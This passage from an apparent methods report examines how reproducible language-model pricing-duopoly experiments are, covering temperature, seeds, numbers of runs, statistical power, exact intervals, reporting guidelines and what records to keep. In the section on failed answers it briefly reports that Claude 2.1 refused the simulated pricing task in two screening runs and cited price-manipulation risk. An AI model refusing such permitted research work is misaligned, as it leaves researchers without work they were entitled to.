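| Two firms, 3,000 periods | 6,000 | Practically 0 | 0.2% | 55% |

If 1 percent of calls returned a different price when repeated, half of repeated duopoly runs would depart from the original by period 35. A repeated run would have a 95 percent chance of matching the original for all 300 periods only if no more than about one call in 12,000 returned a different price.

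The formula assumes that every call has the same chance of differing and that the calls are independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. A busy hour on the server could affect many calls in one run and none in the next, and then more runs would repeat in full than the formula predicts. Calls in the first few periods may also be more likely to differ, because the model is still trying different prices and two of them may be almost equally likely, whereas in a settled market one price may be nearly certain. The calculation also leaves out the notes, which can change while the price stays the same.

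No repeated-call study reports ε for a pricing prompt, but results for GPT-4o at a temperature of 0 suggest how much ε may vary between tasks. If all questions in a set were equally stable, the agreement over ten runs would imply that about 0.04 percent of calls give a different answer on questions about following directions, and 4 percent on accounting questions. A run of 600 calls would then keep the same path throughout 79 percent of the time at the first rate and almost never at the second.

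A researcher can estimate ε directly by sending saved pricing prompts repeatedly, but showing that ε is small takes many calls. If 300 calls all return the same price, ε could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out an ε above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 identical results.

Two runs that diverge can still end at the same price level. A chance price cut fades after a few periods if the model tends towards one price whatever the recent history, but it can lead to a different outcome if early prices determine later ones. Both kinds of market seem to exist, since Lee's Claude markets all settled above the competitive level, while his GPT markets ended in three separate groups under identical settings.

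### Repeating one path or estimating a distribution

Researchers disagree about which settings to use. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, recommend the provider's default temperature and a fixed seed. They had four models make a series of choices, such as how to divide points between two accounts, and scored how consistently each model pursued some goal. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 made no difference to the scores. They also reviewed 12 published experiments, of which two had tested several temperatures and found no significant difference.

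This evidence is of limited use for pricing. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.994 and 1.000 out of 1 at their default temperatures, so a lower temperature could hardly have made them more consistent. The score also measures only whether a model's choices are consistent with each other, not which choices it makes. A seller that always charges 1.50 is as consistent as one that always charges 1.80, though only the higher price is far above the competitive price.

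The default temperature also differs between models. Wang and colleagues list defaults of 1 for GPT-4o, 0.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3. Comparing models at their defaults can therefore change the temperature along with the model. Lee did not have this problem, because all four of his providers gave the default as 1.0.

In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o and two Claude models set the minimum price in a series of 60 auctions as the main task. They ran each set-up three times, found correlations above 0.99 between the runs, and reported only the first. Prices and profits were also consistent across temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0.

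This may have been reasonable for their task, but a pricing duopoly is different. The bidders in the auctions were simulated and did not respond to the seller's earlier prices, so one unusual decision could not cause a rival to react. Sellers with the same profile also faced the same bids, and Feng and colleagues note that profit depended mainly on the bids. Profits would therefore have moved together even if the models had chosen somewhat different prices.

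Prices in two markets can also be highly correlated when their levels differ. If prices are 1.50, 1.52 and 1.54 in one market and 1.80, 1.82 and 1.84 in another, the correlation is 1, but the average price index is about 0.10 in the first market and 0.77 in the second. To justify reporting a single run, researchers would have to show that the final prices agree, and the final prices in Lee's GPT markets did not.

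Other researchers avoid low temperatures because they want more variation. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) uses temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 and excludes 0 because the answers would be deterministic. The repeated-call experiments show that served models' answers can still vary at 0. The concern is still sound, because this variation comes from rounding and server traffic and does not show how likely the model was to choose another price.

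Suppose a model has a 55 percent chance of opening at 1.80 and a 45 percent chance of opening at 1.40, and the opening price determines where the market ends up. At a temperature of 1, about 12 of 21 runs would end with high prices. At a temperature of 0, all 21 probably would, because the gap between the two prices' scores is too wide for rounding to reverse. The results would look extremely reliable because the researcher would have observed the same path 21 times. Any confidence interval based on these runs would be far too narrow to describe the model at its usual setting.

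*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which compares language models with human subjects in nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, helps to reconcile the two positions. The models reproduced the human studies' hypothesis tests about equally often at different temperatures, but higher temperatures spread out the answers and brought their distribution closer to that of the human subjects. Temperature may therefore have little effect on whether P1 leads to higher prices than P2, but a considerable effect on the share of markets that end near the monopoly price.

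A temperature of 1 does not guarantee variety either. In all 100 simulations by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o played the responder in a bargaining game and was willing to accept as little as one dollar. Lee's Claude-run firms set an opening price of 2.50 in every run. At a temperature of 0, the setting produces most of the agreement between runs. At the default temperature, such agreement is a finding about the model, because other answers were possible but the model gave them too little probability to appear.

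*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that three small open-weight models gave nearly deterministic answers when rating statements at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, because average ratings barely differed between repetitions. This does not rule out variation in single answers from call to call, which the statistical model would have counted as unexplained noise.

The best settings depend on why the run is being repeated. Someone who wants to check the program, or find out why one market ended at a price of 3.00, needs to reproduce the same run. A temperature of 0 or a fixed seed helps, and on a privately run model, software that adds numbers in a fixed order can make the repetition exact. With a served model, it is more dependable to feed the saved prices back into the market program, which can recreate the whole run without calling the model.

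Saved text also lets a researcher test the effect of a price cut without rerunning the earlier periods. The researcher loads the history and notes from period 200, then runs many continuations in which one firm is forced to cut its price and many in which it chooses its price as usual. Both sets start from the same point, and the random differences between runs average out.

Measuring how often a model ends up with high prices requires independent runs at the temperature firms would use. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) sets the temperature to 1.0 to measure how consistent agents are as customers use them. The tools in that study always return the same output for the same input, so any variation comes from the model. The same is true of the pricing duopoly, because its demand formula has no random component.

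Fixing seeds is compatible with this aim as long as each run has a different one. If all 21 runs used the same seed and it made sampling repeatable, the runs would be identical even at a temperature of 1. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated online forum that the researchers ran 30 times with the same parameters but a different seed each time (42 to 71). They treat the variation between runs as part of the result, since chance events early in a simulation can shape what follows. Listing the seeds would also let others try to repeat any run.

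The provider does not let researchers lower the temperature of the GPT-5 models or GPT-6 Astra, and its newer interface apparently does not let them set a seed. Researchers can save one path and replay it, but any new call to the model is another draw from the distribution.

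## What a small number of runs can show

Each of the 21 GPT-4 runs with P1 produced 600 prices, one for each of two firms in each of 300 periods, for a total of 12,600. Prices from the same run are not independent, so each run counts as one draw from the range of outcomes the model can produce. How well researchers can estimate that range depends on the number of runs.

### The run as the unit of analysis

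Each run counts as one independent observation, as long as the model stays the same and the random draws differ. Separate runs share no history, so one run's deviation from the average doesn't help predict another's. Within a run, once the market has settled at 1.80, the price in period 250 adds almost no information to the price in period 249. The second firm's prices add little either, because that firm sees the first firm's prices and responds to them.

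A standard formula converts correlated observations into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of periods across all runs, m is the number of periods per run, and r is the correlation between periods of the same run. The effective sample size is n if r is 0, and falls to the number of runs if r is 1.

Three runs of 300 periods give 900 observations. If r, the correlation between prices in the same run, is 0.5, the effective sample size is 900 ÷ 150.5, or about six. The average of the 900 prices is then only as precise as the average of six prices from six different runs. Making each run ten times longer would give 9,000 observations, but the effective sample size would still be about six. A researcher who treated the 900 prices as independent would report a standard error about 12 times too small.

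The formula assumes that all periods of a run are equally correlated. In practice, neighbouring periods resemble each other more than distant ones, so the result is approximate.

To measure how strongly outcomes within a run depend on each other, Lee computed the profit index for three 50-period segments of every run and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.99, depending on which models were in the market. In the GPT markets, the variance was 0.416 between runs and only 0.017 within runs. Averaging all three segments instead of using one would therefore reduce the variance of the estimated mean by less than 3 percent, while tripling the number of runs would reduce it by two thirds. For this reason, Lee treats each run as a single observation.

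When a language-model test asks several questions about one text, the answers can be correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group of questions. On one reading test, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The same method applies to a pricing experiment if each run is treated as a cluster.

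The main price comparisons between P1 and P2 count each run once. Fish and colleagues used one firm's price from each run, and Garra used one average per run. It is less clear whether Fish and colleagues also did this in the experiment where they replaced GPT-4's notes. They inserted three different sentences about avoiding price wars for both firms at 12 points in each of the 42 original markets, which gave 3,024 new prices. These were 0.039 higher on average than the original prices (p < 0.0001).

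The analysis used Welch's t-test, which assumes independent observations, but each market supplied 72 of the 3,024 observations. If the effects within a market had a correlation of only 0.1, the full set would carry about as much information as 370 independent observations. The result might well hold after correcting for this. Averaging the effect within each market and testing the 42 averages would show whether it does, without new model calls.

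### When every run gives the same answer

Miller's formula for the standard error of a share s, √(s(1 − s)/n), is an approximation for tests with many questions and fails for a handful of runs. If prices end above the Bertrand–Nash price in all three runs of an experiment, s is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero. Taken literally, this would mean that three runs prove the model always sets high prices.

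An exact interval avoids this problem. If the true share of supracompetitive runs is θ, the probability that all n runs are supracompetitive is θⁿ. The lower end of the 95 percent interval is the θ for which this probability is 2.5 percent. For three runs, the lower end is 29 percent, since 0.29³ is about 0.025.

| Runs, all supracompetitive | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
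| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 8 of 8 | 63% to 100% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| 21 of 21 | 84% to 100% |

Three runs are too few to show that high prices are more common than competitive ones, even if all three end in high prices. Eight runs that all end in high prices can show this, but a third of markets might still turn out differently.

The monopoly screening test that led Fish and colleagues to choose GPT-4 had three runs per model. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three runs, and the four other models never found it. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-4's success rate starts at 29 percent, and the interval for each of the other models ends at 71 percent, so they overlap widely. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, gives a p-value of 0.10 for three successes against none.

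The screening runs contained more information than these counts. GPT-4 earned at least 99 percent of the best possible profit in 96 percent of the later periods, which would be very unlikely to happen by luck. A later check, in which the team erased GPT-4's notes in half of the runs, was large enough to show that the notes mattered, since GPT-4 passed 12 of 12 runs with them and 6 of 12 without them (p = 0.014).

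In Garra's repetition, 16 of 21 markets under P1 ended above the Bertrand–Nash price. The exact interval for that share is 53 to 92 percent, so high prices are probably the usual outcome for DeepSeek-V3.1, but their frequency is uncertain. All seven runs at the first currency scale ended above the benchmark, and a researcher who stopped there might have reported that P1 always leads to high prices. However, the exact interval for seven of seven starts at 59 percent, which is low enough to allow for the five exceptions among the other 14 runs.

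These intervals cover only the chance variation between runs of one model in one set-up, not any difference that another model or prompt might make.

### How large a difference an experiment can detect

The power of an experiment is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of runs needed per prompt is then roughly

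n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the difference between the two average prices, divided by the standard deviation of prices between runs. For a difference of one standard deviation this gives 15.7. Because researchers must also estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs, the actual requirement is about 17 runs per prompt.

Converting d to a price requires the standard deviation across runs. Garra's comparison of seven runs per prompt implies a value of about 0.20, which the last column uses.

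| Runs per prompt | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time | As a price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 standard deviations | 0.61 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| 21 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The monopoly price is 0.45 above the Bertrand–Nash price. With this much variation between runs, three runs per prompt would often be too few to detect a shift from the Bertrand–Nash price all the way to the monopoly price. Eight runs can detect a shift of about two thirds of that difference, and 21 runs can detect a shift of about two fifths.

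The original experiment was large enough for its main finding. With 21 runs per prompt, a p-value below 0.00001 implies that P1 and P2 differed by at least 1.5 standard deviations. Fish and colleagues also found a clear difference (p < 0.001) in 21 runs per prompt with random shocks to demand. When one firm had a better product than the other, the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), and they cite the sample size, which was 12 runs per prompt. But 12 runs are enough to detect a difference of 1.5 standard deviations more than nine times in ten, so the wording probably also mattered less in that market, or prices varied more.

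Low power causes the most trouble when researchers interpret a non-significant result. Garra tested three antitrust measures with seven runs per prompt. One measure added a third seller. The other two kept the duopoly; one added a sentence to the prompt warning that a regulator monitors the market, and the other subtracted expected damages from a firm's profit when prices stayed high.

| Condition | Average price, P1 | Average price, P2 | Gap | p-value |
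|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 1.730 | 1.398 | 0.332 | 0.01 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 0.129 | 0.25 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 1.432 | 0.076 | 0.48 |

Garra's conclusion that the damages rule removes the significant gap between the prompts is literally true, but seven runs per prompt would usually miss a gap of 0.076 or 0.129 even if it were real. The relevant question is whether the gap shrank. It fell by 0.203 with the warning and by 0.256 with the damages rule, but the reported p-values imply that these reductions are only about 1.3 and 1.7 standard errors, so neither is significant at the 5 percent level. Garra calls the estimated effects exploratory. The gap may well have narrowed, but confirming that would take more runs.

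### Markets that settle at different levels

The calculations above work best when runs scatter around one typical price, but runs of language-model markets often do not. Suppose 11 of 21 runs settle at 1.90, close to the monopoly price, and the other 10 at 1.50, close to the competitive price. The mean is 1.71, although no run settles at that price. A reader who sees only the mean would wrongly conclude that prices are moderately high in every run.

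The median is 1.90, which does not reflect the second group. It is also unstable, because if a repetition has 10 runs at the high price and 11 at the low one, the median drops to 1.50, while the mean falls only from 1.71 to 1.69. A median is more useful when most runs are close together and a few are extreme, as may have happened with GPT-5.2.

In the example, it is better to show all 21 prices and state the share of runs in each group. The high-price group has 52 percent of the runs, with an exact interval from 30 to 74 percent. Comparing shares takes many runs. A researcher needs about 40 runs per prompt to distinguish a prompt that leads to high prices 50 percent of the time from one that does so 80 percent of the time, with the usual 80 percent power.

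The bootstrap estimates how much a summary could change by chance. A program draws 21 runs at random from the original 21, allowing repeats, and calculates the mean. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. The program must draw whole runs, since drawing single periods would again treat periods in the same run as independent. In the example, the interval for the mean is 1.63 to 1.79. The interval for the median is 1.50 to 1.90, which is too wide for the median to be reliable.

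Bootstrap intervals also need not be symmetric, which matters because a market's average profit index cannot exceed 1. Lee's Gemini markets had a mean index of 0.72 and a standard deviation of about 0.39. With only three runs and the same mean and standard deviation, a conventional symmetric interval would extend to 1.68, an impossible value. The author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) warns against such error bars. Lee's bootstrap interval for his 20 runs is 0.54 to 0.87.

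Even a sound interval for the mean can mislead when reported alone. Lee's interval for the GPT markets, −0.45 to 0.17, includes the competitive value of zero, but none of those markets ended near the competitive price.

The bootstrap also cannot reveal an outcome that never occurred in the sample. If one market in ten ends in a third state, the chance of never seeing that state is 73 percent with three runs, 43 percent with eight and 11 percent with 21.

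Having several groups also affects what counts as a successful replication. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) propose in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that a replication succeeds when it recovers the same distribution of results, and they recommend reporting the centre and spread of repeated runs. They write mainly about using language models to label texts, but their standard also suits pricing experiments. However, small samples make it too easy to meet.

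The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common way to compare two distributions, measures the largest gap between two studies in the share of runs below any given price. With 21 runs in each study, this gap must be at least 9 runs out of 21 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Two studies could therefore differ by 7 runs out of 21, or a third, and still be counted as replications of each other.

### Choices made after seeing results

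All of these calculations assume that the researchers decided what to run and how to analyse it before they saw the results. Suppose instead that they compare two prompts after 7, 14 and 21 runs of each, and stop as soon as the p-value is below 0.05. If the choice of prompt makes no difference, they will still report a difference about 11 percent of the time, rather than 5 percent.

Run length raises a similar issue, because a researcher who watches prices fall could stop at a convenient moment. In Lee's 300-period pilot, outcomes over periods 151 to 200 were almost the same as over periods 251 to 300, so he ran the main experiment for 200 periods.

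Experiments also need a rule for failed answers. Fish and colleagues repeated a request up to ten times when the answer did not follow the required format, and they stopped the run after ten failures in a row. In the screening test, only 0.3 percent of requests to GPT-4 had to be repeated, and no duopoly run was stopped for this reason. But two of the three screening runs with Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, ended by period 6 because the model refused the task. One refusal mentioned the risk of manipulating prices or taking advantage of consumers.

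Retrying failed requests does not bias the results if the failures are random. But if a model refuses more often when prices are high, retrying replaces those refusals with answers, and the experiment overstates how readily the model would charge high prices. Leaving out stopped runs can also make a result look more certain than it is. If two of ten runs stop early and the other eight end with high prices, the interval for 8 of 8 has a lower bound of 63 percent. Counting the two stopped runs as competitive, the most cautious assumption, reduces that bound to 44 percent.

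Lee used a different rule, keeping a firm's previous price when his program could not read the answer. This makes prices look slightly steadier than they are, but the rule applied to only 62 of 44,000 GPT decisions and two DeepSeek decisions, too few to affect the results.

Researchers have even more freedom in choosing prompts. They seldom report every prompt they tried, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that this leaves room for selective reporting as well as honest error. If someone tests ten wording changes that have no effect, the chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5 percent level is about 40 percent.

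In the example prompt in their appendix, Fish and colleagues tell the model to pay careful attention to the competitor's price. Neither P1 nor P2 contains this instruction, so the team probably wrote at least one other version. This hardly matters for the price difference between P1 and P2, which would have a p-value below 0.001 even after a correction for 100 attempts. The difference in profits was significant only at the 5 percent level and would not remain significant after the same correction.

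The choice of statistical test can decide a borderline case. Lee reports two tests for the effect of mixing models: a permutation test, which he names as his main test, and a Mann–Whitney test. For markets with all four models, the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.017, or 0.117 after correction for seven comparisons. The Mann–Whitney test gives 0.049 after the same correction, and Lee relies on that figure to conclude that these markets are significantly less collusive.

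The mean profit index for the same markets depends on the outcome window. It was 0.02 over the last 50 periods but 0.15 over the last 100. This was the largest change for any composition, and most others changed by less than 0.05. Garra also repeated its analysis of price responses for earlier periods, after noticing that prices had settled. It published the results for every window, which makes it much easier for readers to judge the choice.

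### What more runs cost

Researchers often make few runs because each one takes hundreds of paid calls, but with inexpensive models the total cost is small. Garra spent about $100 on everything, including 84 market runs, so each run cost no more than $1.20. At that price, 17 runs for each of two prompts cost about $40. Doubling Garra's 42 baseline runs would have cost another $50 and reduced the smallest detectable difference from 0.9 to 0.6 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 64 runs per prompt, or about $150 for two prompts.

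Lee's experiment was much larger, with 220 markets, but probably no more expensive. At the list prices he gives, the models' answers cost about $36. He does not say how much text he sent, but if each request contained 1,000 tokens, the input would have added about $70, bringing the total to a little over $100, or about 50 cents per market.

Large models that reason at length cost far more to run. If each run cost 50 times as much as Garra's, 34 runs would cost about $2,000. That would be an obstacle for a student, but less of one for a competition authority or a company that plans to use the model to set its prices.

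With a fixed number of calls, the number of runs usually matters more than their length. The 96,000 calls that Bagaria and colleagues used for 16 long duopoly runs would have been enough for 160 runs of 300 periods, or 80 per model instead of eight. If all 80 had ended with high prices, the exact confidence interval for the share of such runs would have started at 95 percent. They needed long runs to see whether prices eventually fall, but a researcher could extend a few runs and keep the rest short.

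Comparing matched runs also saves money, because fewer runs are needed. Miller recommends testing two models on the same questions so that differences in difficulty cancel out. In a pricing experiment, continuing a treated and an untreated version from the same saved period has a similar effect. If the two versions' outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, ten such pairs can detect a difference of one standard deviation, which would otherwise take 17 separate runs per condition.

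Lowering the temperature makes answers vary less, but Miller advises against using it to reduce the number of runs unless the lower temperature is itself the object of study. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At a temperature of 0, each probability becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The answers to any one question no longer vary, but the researcher needs more questions to estimate the average.

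## What studies report and what guidelines ask for

If a paper on a pricing experiment leaves out the model version or the rule for handling failed answers, a researcher who repeats the experiment may unknowingly run a different one. The original team can often supply a missing setting later, but nobody can recover the model's answers if the team did not save them and the provider has since retired the model.

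### What the pricing studies disclose

The table covers six studies, with separate rows for the two experiments by Fish and colleagues. A dash means that no entry was confirmed for that item, though the paper may still report it.

| Study | Model as named | Fixed version? | Temperature | Runs per condition | Collection dates | Prompts | Failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues, original | GPT-4, version 0613 | Yes, snapshot | 1 | 21 | December 2023 to January 2024 | P1 and P2 printed, the rest in an appendix | Up to 10 retries, then the run stops |
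| Fish and colleagues, repetition | GPT-5.2 | — | — | 21 | February 2026 | P1 | — |
| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1 at DeepInfra | Public weights, run by a host | — | 21, then 7 for antitrust measures | — | P1, P2 and the warning printed | — |
| Bagaria and colleagues | GPT-4o, o3-mini | — | — | 8 | — | P1 with British spelling | — |
| Lee | Four names, such as gpt-5-nano | No, undated names | Default, 1.0 | 20 | 16 and 17 September 2026 | Both messages printed in full | Firm keeps its previous price |
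| Bichler and colleagues | Mainly Gemini 3 Flash | — | 0.7, where accepted | 1 to 10 | — | P1 or a neutral text | — |
| Keppo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, GPT-5-mini | Public weights for DeepSeek | — | 10, or 5 with GPT-5-mini | — | — | — |

The table has no columns for seeds, public code or raw outputs because we found no confirmed entry for them in any of the six studies. Fish and colleagues' implementation details cover the model version, temperature, price extraction, retries and request layout, but not a seed. Bichler and colleagues do report ten seeds per pairing for the conventional learning programs they compared with the language models.

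Lee's undated model names don't identify the exact versions, but the two dates he reports partly make up for this. If a provider later publishes when it moved an alias to a new version, a reader can work out which version Lee used on those days.

Dates can also affect how readers interpret a result. Fish and colleagues tried a third instruction text, P3, which changes P2 to say that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. In theory, this should lower prices. Prices averaged 1.685 over 12 runs, almost the same as the 1.689 under P2. But the team collected the P3 data in March and April 2025, more than a year after the P2 data, so the comparison assumes that the served model had not changed. A few new P2 runs alongside the P3 runs would have tested this assumption. Readers can spot the gap only because the paper dates each batch.

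A full prompt contains more than the instruction text. Fish and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a price ceiling of 2.34 times the monopoly price, about 4.50 in the standard duopoly, to discourage extremely high prices. Lee told his models to keep prices between 0 and 5. Every Claude firm opened at 2.50, the middle of that range, so the stated limits may have determined the opening price. Because Lee prints both messages word for word, another researcher could test this by changing only the upper limit.

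Some studies describe the market more completely than they describe their calls to the model. Garra gives the formula and every parameter of the rule that subtracts expected damages from profits, including the 25-period window over which it averages prices, so another researcher can rebuild the rule exactly. Keppo and colleagues write that choosing an open model ensures full replicability, but this also requires the prompts and settings.

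Bichler and colleagues use short codes for their set-ups. In P-R-1, the model outputs a single price (P), receives the raw history (R) and responds every period (1). In D-S-25, it outputs a probability distribution (D), receives a summary (S) and responds every 25 periods. They warn that the codes are not complete specifications, and they list the prompt, the stored notes and the available prices separately. A paper that reported only the model and the prompt would omit differences that can change prices.

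### How often papers report these details

Counts of what authors report come from neighbouring fields. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites two. For one of them, Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers about language models from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and provided code or other files. Only five of the 18 (28 percent) had files complete enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the original results.

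Five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate. None succeeded, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate extends to 52 percent. The 13 incomplete packages are stronger evidence that a public archive can lack something essential.

In the other count, Evertz and colleagues looked for problems specific to language models in 72 peer-reviewed papers on computer security and software engineering from 2023 and 2024. They found at least one in every paper. The papers themselves discussed only 15.7 percent of the problems found.

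Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 papers on economic experiments from leading journals and conferences. They chose published papers because the procedures were final and many came with code. Taking the GPT models as an example, they found that three papers set the temperature to 0, five set it to 1 and one set it to 0.7.

Four of the 12 papers (33 percent) reported how often the model failed to give a valid answer. The exact confidence interval for that share is 10 to 65 percent, and papers in leading journals may not be typical. Unlike most of the 12, Fish and colleagues and Lee both report this failure rate.

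### Where the guidelines differ

The guidelines for software engineering come from 22 researchers, who last revised them in June 2026. Baltes and colleagues ask authors to:

- state where they used a language model and in what role
- report its version, configuration and any customisation
- describe the prompts and the rest of the system
- provide session traces, which are logs of the exchanges with the model and of what the surrounding program did
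- choose suitable baselines, benchmarks and measures
- include an open model as a baseline
- check the model's output against human judgment
- discuss limitations and what they did about them

Some of these are required and others recommended, depending on the type of study. The guidelines also specify whether information belongs in the paper or may go in supplementary files.

Two of the eight points are hard to apply to pricing. Human judgment is a sensible check when a model labels text or rates software, but in a simulated market the demand formula determines the competitive and monopoly prices. An open baseline was also hard to provide when the GPT-4 experiment began. Fish and colleagues included the open model Llama 2 Chat 13B in their monopoly screening test, but none of its three runs produced valid output. DeepSeek-V3.1 has passed such a test, so a new study could more easily include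 an open model.

Researchers disagree about how much of the prompt to publish. Baltes and colleagues generally want full disclosure, with exceptions for privacy and confidentiality. They contrast this with guidelines by Navarro and colleagues for research on how people use computers, which base disclosure on how central a prompt is to the paper's claims. Full disclosure suits pricing experiments better, because authors may not know which details matter. For example, a price limit that seems minor can lead every firm to open at the midpoint of the allowed range.

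In political science, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask for code, prompts, training data, trained models and the codebooks that define each label. They also propose a standard script for prompts, so that wording varies less between studies. A script is less useful in pricing research, where experiments often test the wording itself.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call a study replicable if the same data, code and model give the same results, reproducible if the same model gives similar findings on new data, and robust if different models give similar findings on the same data. Dreber and Johannesson speak of replicability only when the data are new. Reporting only that a pricing result "replicates" can therefore mislead readers from another field. It is clearer to state which of the data, code and model stayed the same.

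Both sets of guidelines favour open models, but for different purposes. Baltes and colleagues ask researchers to include an open model as a point of comparison. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask them to label the same texts with several open models and combine the labels, so that the result depends less on any one model. Combining prices in this way would create a new pricing agent, so a pricing study should report each model separately.

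Experimental economists start from established rules for human subjects. Among these, Wang and colleagues list clear, neutral instructions, examples, comprehension questions, and measures to stop subjects from communicating. In their baseline, they followed procedures from human experiments closely, and even told the models that one randomly selected round would determine the payment.

Some of these rules have counterparts in the GPT-4 experiment. The monopoly screening test serves much the same purpose as a comprehension test. Fish and colleagues also asked the P1 agents whether a price below the competitor's typically sells more, and the agents consistently said yes. The team used a service that did not train its models on their requests, to prevent hidden communication. Otherwise, information from one firm's prompts could in principle have reached another firm through a later version of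 the model.

Matching human experiments closely is less suitable when the aim is to predict how firms' software will behave. A company has no reason to give its pricing agent hypothetical payments or a comprehension quiz, and these could change the prices. Wang and colleagues found that replacing open answers with multiple-choice options changed the choices of all four models in about half of their games.

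Their method for choosing the number of runs is easier to apply to pricing. Before comparing conditions, they used the spread of results in an earlier study to calculate that they needed 24 simulations per condition for decisions about risk and 18 for decisions about sharing. They then ran 100. A pricing team could calculate how many runs it needs from the spread in Garra's or Lee's markets.

### An example of a margin fixed in advance

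If a successful replication has to recover the same distribution of results, researchers must decide how close the two distributions need to be. A small replication will seldom find a significant difference, so it is better to choose a margin before collecting data, based on the largest difference that would leave the original conclusion intact.

In Lee's Claude markets, for example, the mean profit index over 20 runs was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.70 to 0.88, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.2 between runs. A margin of 0.19 allows the mean to fall as low as 0.60, Lee's threshold for a near-monopoly run, or rise as high as 0.98, almost the full monopoly profit.

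The repetition succeeds if the 90 percent interval for the difference between the two means lies entirely between −0.19 and 0.19. This equivalence test combines two tests, one for a difference that is too low and one for a difference that is too high, each with a 5 percent risk of error. The table shows four possible repetitions, assuming the same spread as in the original.

| Runs in the repetition | Mean index | 90% interval for the difference | Result |
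|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | −0.15 to 0.07 | Success |
| 20 | 0.69 | −0.21 to 0.01 | Undecided |
| 20 | 0.45 | −0.45 to −0.23 | Failure |
| 3 | 0.79 | −0.22 to 0.22 | Undecided |

In the second case, the difference is not significant in an ordinary test (p = 0.13), so a researcher might wrongly report that the result had replicated. In the last case, the mean matches the original exactly, but three runs are too few to rule out a large difference.

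With 20 runs, any mean from 0.71 to 0.87 counts as a success. If the model behaves exactly as it did before, a repetition of this size has about an 80 percent chance of succeeding. The chance is about 90 percent with 40 runs and about 30 percent with seven, so a team limited to seven runs will probably get an undecided result.

The plan also needs a rule for individual markets, because the mean can hide a new kind of outcome. Suppose 16 runs have an index of 0.98 and four have an index of 0.03. The mean is again 0.79, and the interval of −0.17 to 0.17 meets the condition, although four markets are almost competitive. None of Lee's 20 Claude markets ended near the competitive level, which is compatible with a true share of such markets of up to 17 percent. The researchers could therefore allow at most three almost competitive markets in 20.

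A margin would also help in comparing P3 with P2. Fish and colleagues call the average prices "quite similar", and they differ by only 0.004. If GPT-4's prices varied between runs as much as DeepSeek-V3.1's did, the 90 percent interval for the difference would run from about −0.13 to 0.12, so P3 could have lowered prices by more than a quarter of the distance between the monopoly and Bertrand–Nash prices. The margin determines whether that counts as similar, and it is more credible if the team chooses it before seeing the data.

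### The smallest useful record

The record should let other researchers repeat a run while the model is available and reanalyse the saved answers after its retirement.

| What to save | To repeat the run | To reanalyse it |
|---|---|---|
| Market program, including demand parameters, rounding and benchmark prices | Needed | Needed |
| Complete prompt templates, with the division between system and user prompt | Needed | Needed |
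| Model name, provider or host, and the time of each call | Needed | Needed to look for changes during the experiment |
| All settings sent, and the default values of those left out | Needed | Useful |
| Rules for extracting prices, handling failures and ending a run | Needed | Needed |
| Every raw answer, including failed ones, labelled by run, period and firm | Useful for comparison | Needed |

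Some interfaces return the name of the model version that produced the response. Researchers should save this name as well as the one they requested, since it may show which version an alias pointed to. For open-weight models, they should also record the exact weights file and the version of the software that ran it.

A table of final prices is much smaller than the raw answers, but it omits the models' notes and explanations, and readers can't use it to check whether the prices were extracted correctly.

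Researchers do not have to store the full text of every prompt. In the standard duopoly, they can rebuild each prompt from the template, the saved prices and the saved answers. The market program can calculate sales and profits from the prices, and the answers include the notes. If the experiment has other random elements, the record must include them too. For example, Fish and colleagues varied demand at random in one test, and Lee randomly assigned models to firm positions.

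Such a record takes up little space. Lee's models produced an average of 73 to 112 tokens per call, or almost 16 million tokens over 176,000 calls. At roughly four characters per token, all the answers would fit in about 63 megabytes. Token counts are also worth saving because a provider may charge for reasoning text without returning it, and an unusually high count can show that a model reasoned more than the researchers intended.

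Before publishing, the team can save a few prompts exactly as the program sent them and ask a colleague outside the project to rebuild them from the rest of the record. If a rebuilt prompt differs from the saved one by even a line, the team can find what the record is missing while the model is still available.

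## Inference from tested models to a class of models

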